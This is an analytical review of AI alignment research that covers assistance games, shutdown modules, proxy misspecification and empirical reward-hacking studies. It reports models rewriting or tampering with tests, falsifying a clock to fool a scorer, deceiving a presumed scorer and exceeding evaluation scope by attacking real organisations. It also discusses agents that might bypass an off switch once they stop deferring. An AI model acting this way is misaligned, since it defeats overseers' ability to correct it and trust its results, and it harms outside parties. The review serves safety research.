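The system is unsure about θ and treats the person's orders as evidence about it, as an assistance game requires, but the error lies outside what it is unsure about. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes the debate over whether this way of learning from people is a feature or a bug. The results are compatible because Milli and colleagues' guarantee requires a correct model, which Carey's system lacks. The disagreement is therefore about how nearly correct a real system's model is likely to be.

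### An agent that has finished learning

An agent asks because it expects to learn something from the answer, so it has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain. Two weeks of praise from a manager who saw only a corrupted M raised the support-desk agent's belief from 60% to 99%. If asking takes up manager time worth 0.05 points, the agent stops asking once it is 97.5% sure.

Once an agent has learned everything it can from people's reactions, it maximises its final estimate of their goal. If that estimate is wrong, the agent has no reason to accept correction. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

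The models' results support the objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when an assistance game has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase, the robot's best plan in deployment is to maximise reward for the average θ under its belief. In the off-switch game, the robot's incentive to wait falls to zero as its uncertainty does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from other sources, and then decide whether to act.

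Milli and colleagues prove that if an agent's estimate of the goal converges to the truth, it ends up following orders exactly when they are the best ones. This suggests that an agent that has learned the right goal doesn't need to defer, though it could still need correction because the person may know facts about the world that it doesn't. A larger problem is that an agent can also finish learning with a wrong goal if the right one was never among those it considered.

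Designers could try to keep the list broad, as Milli and colleagues' results on extra features suggest. Carey objects that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. A real system would use approximations, which would also have to be free of relevant errors.

An agent in a changing world is also unlikely ever to finish learning. However many maps of dirt and grass the robot sees, it learns nothing about lava. This is a good answer for situations that the agent recognises as new. But the support-desk agent closes unsolved tickets every week and gets praised for it, so closing them soon stops looking new.

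The remaining option is to make the agent obey regardless of its estimate. If Carey's system has to shut down when told to, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it does something else. This earns 1 point in 90% of games and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9. Carey argues that verifying one small shutdown module is more realistic than verifying a whole prior and reward function.

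The module works only if the system can't avoid it, because a faulty system that can bypass the state where the button works will do so. Designers can try to remove this incentive by giving the system as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's examples, this works if bypassing the state slightly reduces the system's reward, but fails if bypassing it increases the reward even slightly.

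*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general no-go result for agents that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs. Its agent can shut down for a reward of zero or tamper with its reward, which fixes all later rewards at more than twice the normal maximum. Some catastrophic states also have a positive proxy reward. I think the objection succeeds against agents that defer only because they are uncertain. Uncertainty is still useful because it gives an agent a reason to ask before anybody has to shut it down.

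### Revising the proxy

An overseer can also change what it measures, and when. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes but can include only some of them in the proxy that a robot optimises. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, whatever weights the proxy gives the others. This happens because any resource still devoted to an omitted attribute could go to one that the proxy includes.

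Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true goal is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the first two start at 3, and the other two start at 6.4. The total is then 18.8. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement shifts resources towards them. The total rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero.

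The loss can be much worse than this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough. They also show that a person can gain by regularly revising the proxy based on how the robot is currently using resources, even if the robot behaves as badly as each proxy allows. In the example, the overseer could add diversity and well-being to the proxy when the total reaches 20. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also derives its catastrophic results for a fixed objective.

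*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares misspecified rewards with incomplete contracts. People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate it once they know more. The support-desk manager could plan to do the same, but he would have to learn something in the meantime. If he looks only at an M of 93%, he will see no reason to revise anything.

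### Protecting the feedback

Decoupled feedback means that the agent takes one action while the overseer rates another, chosen independently. Suppose an agent in training can either solve a ticket, which deserves approval 80% of the time, or switch off the reopening function, which deserves approval 20% of the time but also makes every rating that day positive. If the overseer rates the action the agent took, switching off the function gets 100% approval, so training favors it over solving the ticket.

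Now suppose the agent is equally likely to take either action, and a separate coin toss decides which action the overseer rates. Half of all ratings are corrupted, but each corrupted rating is equally likely to be about either action. Solving tickets averages 90% approval and switching off the function averages 60%, so training favours solving tickets, whether the agent corrupted the ratings deliberately or by mistake.

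The corruption still halves the difference between the two actions, from 60 percentage points to 30, and if the agent switches the function off on nine days out of ten, the difference falls to 6 points. Decoupling can also fail if the corruption favours a particular answer, for instance because the agent has persuaded the overseer that reopened tickets are a nuisance. Finally, decoupling requires the overseer to be able to judge an action from a description, without waiting to see its results.

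A simpler precaution is to keep one measure that the agent can't alter. The support-desk manager could phone ten customers, chosen at random from the week's 100 tickets, and investigate when six or fewer had their problems solved. If only 30 of the 100 problems were solved, this check would alert him about 99% of the time. In a normal week with 80 solved, it would cause a false alarm about 11% of the time.

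He doesn't have to keep the calls secret, as long as the agent doesn't choose the customers, record their answers or coach them. This is easier to ensure with phone calls than with M, which depends on what customers do after reading the agent's closing note.

### Contracts for an agent with a wrong model

An overseer who knows how an agent is mistaken may be able to compensate for the mistake. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study a principal who pays an agent based on outcomes. The principal knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, but the agent has a different model. For each action it might want, the principal finds the cheapest payments that make that action look best to the agent. It uses the true probabilities to calculate the expected cost and the agent's model to work out which action the agent will prefer.

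For example, suppose careful work takes a support agent 1 unit of effort and solves 80% of problems, while quick closures take none and solve 30%. The manager can see whether each problem is solved and pays a bonus if it is. The agent's beliefs determine how large the bonus has to be to motivate careful work.

| Chance of success the agent expects, quick / careful | Smallest bonus that works | Average payment for careful work |
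| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% / 80% (correct) | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 40% / 60% | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 10% / 90% | 1.25 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the agent expects a small net gain after its effort but only breaks even. Yılmaz and colleagues found something similar in small simulations. With a mismatched agent, the principal promised more but paid less in practice, because the agent overestimated what it would receive.

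The principal doesn't know the agent's model at first. It starts with a list of 300 candidates, offers a contract that suits one of them, and updates its beliefs from what the agent does. Only the agent's choices help identify its model, because outcomes follow the true probabilities. When the list contained the agent's real model and each of the 200 episodes had three steps, the principal's beliefs converged on it. With one step per episode they sometimes didn't, and when the real model was missing from the list, convergence was not guaranteed. Even small errors about the agent's model could lead to large losses for the principal. The researchers haven't yet proved any guarantees for the learning method.

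This agent works for payment and is wrong about the environment, not about what the principal wants. The support-desk manager's agent means well but misunderstands his goal, and he can't see the outcome he would like to pay for. A similar approach might still work for instructions. If he knew that the agent took "get the queue down" to mean "close tickets", he could choose words that lead it to the right action despite the misunderstanding.

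### Which step does each measure interrupt?

At the support desk, the agent drew a wrong inference from ambiguous evidence and acted on it, which changed how M related to G. The manager's feedback then reinforced the agent's mistake.

| Measure | What it interrupts | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistance game | The wrong inference, by giving people a reason to teach | The true goal on the agent's list |
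| Asking first | The action | An overseer who can judge the action |
| Inverse reward design | The step from an instruction to a goal | Knowledge of the settings the instruction was meant for |
| Obedience or a shutdown module | The action, even if the inference is wrong | An agent that can't avoid the order |
| Revising the proxy | Continued pursuit of an incomplete goal | A view of what the proxy leaves out |
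| Decoupled feedback | The effect of corrupted ratings on later learning | Ratings that don't depend on seeing results |
| A measure out of reach | The overseer's dependence on a corrupted M | A source the agent can't influence |
| Contracts | The step from a wrong model to a bad action | Knowledge of the agent's mistake |

Asking first, revising the proxy, and using decoupled feedback all depend on the overseer's judgement, so they do little for a manager who knows only M. Ten phone calls a week could make all three more useful.

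## Do observed AI failures come from mistaken beliefs or from knowing exploitation?

Explaining a goal more clearly helps only if the agent had misunderstood it, so an overseer needs to know whether real AI systems fail for that reason. Researchers call many of these failures reward hacking, but the term doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood its goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Its examples range from padding an answer, which a model can learn without any idea of who will read the answer, to rewriting the tests that check the model's work.

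When the US standards agency NIST judges whether a model cheated on an evaluation, it considers whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not whether the model knew or should have known this. That is sensible for deciding whether a score is valid, because a score earned in the wrong way is misleading regardless of what the model knew, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy.

### What would tell them apart?

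Researchers can state the goal explicitly and see whether the behaviour stops, which would suggest a misunderstanding. But clearer wording usually changes the instruction too. "Don't exploit the tests" clarifies the goal for a mistaken agent, but it also gives one that was knowingly cheating a rule to follow and a hint that somebody may be checking.

Carrying on is therefore more informative than stopping. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be mistaken or gaming, and a clear instruction would stop 90% of mistaken agents and 60% of gaming ones. If the agent stops, the chance that it was mistaken rises only from 50% to 60%. If it carries on, that chance falls to 20%. (These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever clear instructions stop most agents of both kinds.)

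Researchers can also ask the model whether it did what the user wanted, but its answer may be false. A model that knowingly exploited the measure has a reason to claim it misunderstood, and a model that tends to agree may confess because the question sounds like an accusation. Even a sincere "no" may show only that the model recognises the problem once somebody points it out. It would help to ask a fresh copy of the model, before it starts the task, whether the user would want that behaviour.

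Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes that a shortcut isn't what the user wants and then takes it, it is unlikely to have misunderstood the user. Reasoning without such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model did misunderstand, since it may have omitted its real reasons or rationalized a convenient interpretation of the request.

None of these checks can easily tell a gaming agent from one that exploits tests out of a trained habit.

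### Asking a model about its own cheating

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* that models such as OpenAI's o3 had cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on its research-engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts one case in which a model altered the time function to trick the scoring program. When METR asked models about this kind of conduct, they showed that they knew users didn't want it, and they disavowed it.

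The model's later disavowal of the exploit is strong evidence against simple ignorance, because we would expect a mistaken agent to defend what it did. The exploit itself is also evidence against ignorance, since it is hard to think of a request that a falsified clock would satisfy. The disavowal is weaker evidence that the model knowingly chose the exploit at the time, because a trained habit would produce the same exploit and the same disavowal.

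### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark on which an honest agent should always fail. They took 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, in which a model writes a single function, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which it repairs a larger program. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. The researchers told the agents to prioritize the specification, so every pass counted as cheating.

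The tests were altered in two ways. A *one-off* change gives one test a wrong expected answer, such as requiring f(2) to be 5 when the specification makes it 4. A *conflicting* change keeps the right answer and adds the wrong one, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5.

The difference between one-off and conflicting tests helps show what the agent believed. In the one-off version, an agent that took the tests for the real requirements could make f(2) equal 5 in good faith. In the conflicting version, no ordinary function can satisfy both tests, so an agent that passes must have noticed the contradiction or stumbled on a very odd program. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Misplaced trust in the tests could explain some of the 76%, but it poorly explains the 54%.

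The loosest of the four prompts asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A slightly stricter prompt mentioned only the specification. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on over 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The strictest prompt asked the model to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if it found one inconsistent with the specification.

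| Tasks with conflicting tests | Model | Cheating with a looser prompt | Cheating with a strict prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% is what we would expect if the model had misunderstood the user's goal. It may have thought that the user mainly wanted passing tests, which is close to what the loosest prompt asked for. But the strict prompt also forbade working around the tests, so a model that had understood the goal all along might have stopped too. A cleaner experiment would use one prompt to explain that the user will run the function on real data, without forbidding anything, and another to forbid exploits without explaining why. A mistaken agent should exploit the tests less when given only the explanation.

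The SWE-bench results are harder to attribute to misunderstanding. GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks after the researchers had asked it to stop when it found a faulty test. When they also gave agents a phrase that called for human intervention and ended the task at once, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. If the models had simply not noticed the faulty tests, a way to report them should have made little difference. The models could evidently recognise a faulty task most of the time, and cheated when they had no other way to end it.

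The feedback may have given the models some reason to think the user wanted them to cheat. Without the way out, a model that stopped and explained the problem was repeatedly told that its submission had failed. An agent that infers goals from people's reactions could reasonably conclude from this that the tests mattered more than the instructions suggested. But the effect doesn't seem large. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

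Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that models cheat because a task confuses them, but the researchers suggest that cheating, like solving the task, may require some understanding of the program. Most models also cheated more when they had a full set of software tools. The researchers suspect this is because the models' training had used similar tools, which would fit the habit explanation.

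### Tricks and repairs

The way a model cheats is another clue to what it believed. In one example, GPT-5 had to make a value equal two different strings. It wrote a new kind of object that counts as equal to any string, and commented that this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". Nobody had stated that purpose, and no user who wanted a working program would ask for such an object.

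Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly by changing the tests, although the prompt told them not to. Some of these changes look better-intentioned than others. For example, one test wrongly required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke the instruction by reversing this requirement, and added a comment correctly explaining that they are the same object.

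This may be why the way out did much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models. An agent that thinks it has repaired a faulty test has no reason to call for help. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well against this model. (Hiding the tests altogether reduced cheating to nearly zero for all the models, but that reveals little about belief, because an agent can hardly satisfy a false requirement it has never seen.)

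Other cases are ambiguous even with the full transcript. One task asked Claude Opus 4.1 to replace outdated setting names in a database program, but the altered test required the old name to take priority over the new one. The model did what the test required and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second Claude model, which they used as a monitor, accepted the explanation.

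Monitors of this kind caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. The classification of cheating methods can't show how much of this behavior was honest error, because the model that sorted the transcripts was told to assume that every one showed a successful attempt to cheat.

These rates are for models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may cheat more or less often. Among the models tested, more capable ones generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

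### When exploits are allowed

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, gives evidence that models have some view of what people permit. If they had none, allowing an exploit would change only how often they used it. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where such cheating worked.

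The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. The researchers then repeated the training with prompts that described cheating as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour didn't appear.

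The exploits and rewards were of the same kind in both versions, so the difference must come from how the prompts presented them. A plausible explanation is that rewarding an unpermitted exploit also rewards disobedience, which teaches the model to disregard what people want, whereas a permitted exploit is a way of following instructions. This distinction would not affect a literal optimiser, because its reward is the same either way.

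Training may have tied the exploits to the wording of the prompt, without the model consciously considering whether it had permission. The bad behaviour might then return in some other context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers. If so, the remedy would look better in ordinary tests than it is.

The result implies that a model which sincerely but wrongly thought exploits were allowed during training would be in much the same position as one that really had permission. It might later behave better than a model that knew it was breaking the rules. But the tests would be just as unreliable a measure of its work, since both models would pass them without writing correct code.

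In a related 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where reward hacking had occurred or was possible, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. In simulations, the trained model tried to attack other systems, evade monitoring and alter its own reward function. The same model before this training, and Anthropic's released models, didn't behave this badly. The experiment supports the claim that exploits in training can spread to other behaviour, but it didn't test the effect of permission.

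Anthropic also reviewed the environments it was actually using and found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of them. Broken tasks make it harder to tell exploitation from mistake. If an exploit can earn the reward and honest work can't, a model has some reason to conclude that its trainers want the exploit. An overseer who later calls this knowing cheating may be overlooking what the model learned in training.

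### False beliefs in security evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the break-in was out of scope and unethical, and their instructions had limited them to one intended way of solving each task.

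The agents did hold a false belief, but it was about the measure. They thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, so improper answers would have earned full marks. The agents spent much of their effort on deception meant to get past a check that didn't exist. An agent that games a measure can thus be badly mistaken about it, and the mistake can make its behaviour worse.

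This reading is complicated by the requests and assignments the agents sent each other, which some of them may have taken for legitimate instructions. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, and found that these systems tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. That bias would make the agents look better than they were, so it gives little reason to doubt the evidence that they knew.

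Anthropic's case depends much more on mistaken belief. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that the company's models had attacked real organisations in misconfigured evaluations. Prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so they assumed that whatever they could reach was part of the exercise. In Christiano's terms, they were ignorant of the world rather than of anyone's preferences. One model, Claude Mythos 5, noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet.

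The evidence is less favourable to the models after signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that a real company must be part of the exercise, although Anthropic elsewhere gives this explanation for every such run. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, then persuaded itself otherwise, partly because it took the date 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. A third, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

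In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also attributed them to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Motivated reasoning lies between a mistake and knowing exploitation. The agent believes what it says, but partly because the belief lets it continue. Honest errors should make an agent too cautious about as often as too bold, while motivated errors should favour continuing. These incidents can't show which pattern holds, because Anthropic searched for runs in which models had reached real systems. That search would have missed a model that gave up because it mistook a simulated company for a real one.

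In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried eight times to abandon the task before it did any harm. When Anthropic questioned it later, 79% of its answers described the target as something built for the exercise, and the other 21% described it as a real machine that was part of the exercise. None of its answers suggested that the target probably belonged to an unrelated party.

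Those answers fit a sincere mistake. A model that knew better would also have reason to give them, but the transcript supports the sincere reading, since the model considered the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. This hardly excuses the model, because an agent that barely considers whom it may be harming can stay mistaken for a long time.

Most of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. The company has signed an agreement giving METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

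Models' actions in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are harder to explain by misinformation, because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised the test. If they recognised it, their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they act when they think nobody is watching.

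### Corrupted measures and exceeded instructions

An agent can go beyond what its overseer allowed without corrupting any measure. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations measured whether a model could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated target. Breaking into an unrelated company harmed outsiders but presumably couldn't produce that data, so success still meant that the model had retrieved it from the simulated target.

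The OpenAI agents damaged their measure because once they could produce correct answers without solving the tasks, a correct answer was no longer evidence of skill. How much this affected the final scores is unclear, because many runs ended early. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined also contained small falsifications, which made the record less reliable for investigators.

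ImpossibleBench needs more careful interpretation, because the researchers broke the tests before any agent saw them. A pass on those tests is quite a good measure of cheating. But the researchers also inspected some of the transcripts that their monitors had flagged on the ordinary versions of the benchmarks, and most showed real cheating. In those cases, the agents spoiled a measure that had been sound.

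| Case | Reading the evidence favours | Effect on the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's 2025 evaluations | Knowing exploitation, or a habit in a model that knew better | Corrupted |
| ImpossibleBench, LiveCodeBench problems | Unsettled for GPT-5, whose cheating almost stopped with a strict prompt | Already broken by design |
| ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench tasks | Mostly knowing exploitation or habit, with some well-meant repairs | Already broken by design; similar cheating corrupts ordinary tests |
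| Anthropic's 2025 training experiment | Trained exploitation, whose wider effects depended on permission | Corrupted with or without permission |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Knowing exploitation, with a false belief about the scorer | Corrupted, to an uncertain extent |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | Mistaken belief about the world, which some models protected from contrary evidence | Apparently intact; the agents exceeded the intended scope |
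| AISI's evaluation | Unsettled, though false information about internet access can't explain it | No clear sign of corruption; the agent exceeded its authority |

None of these cases clearly combines a sincere mistake about the overseer's goal with a corrupted measure. The repaired Python test comes closest. Claude Sonnet 3.7 may well have thought that its user would want a faulty test corrected, but after the correction, passing the test depended on the model's judgement instead of the user's. The model was right about Python, but the test would still have passed if it had been wrong.
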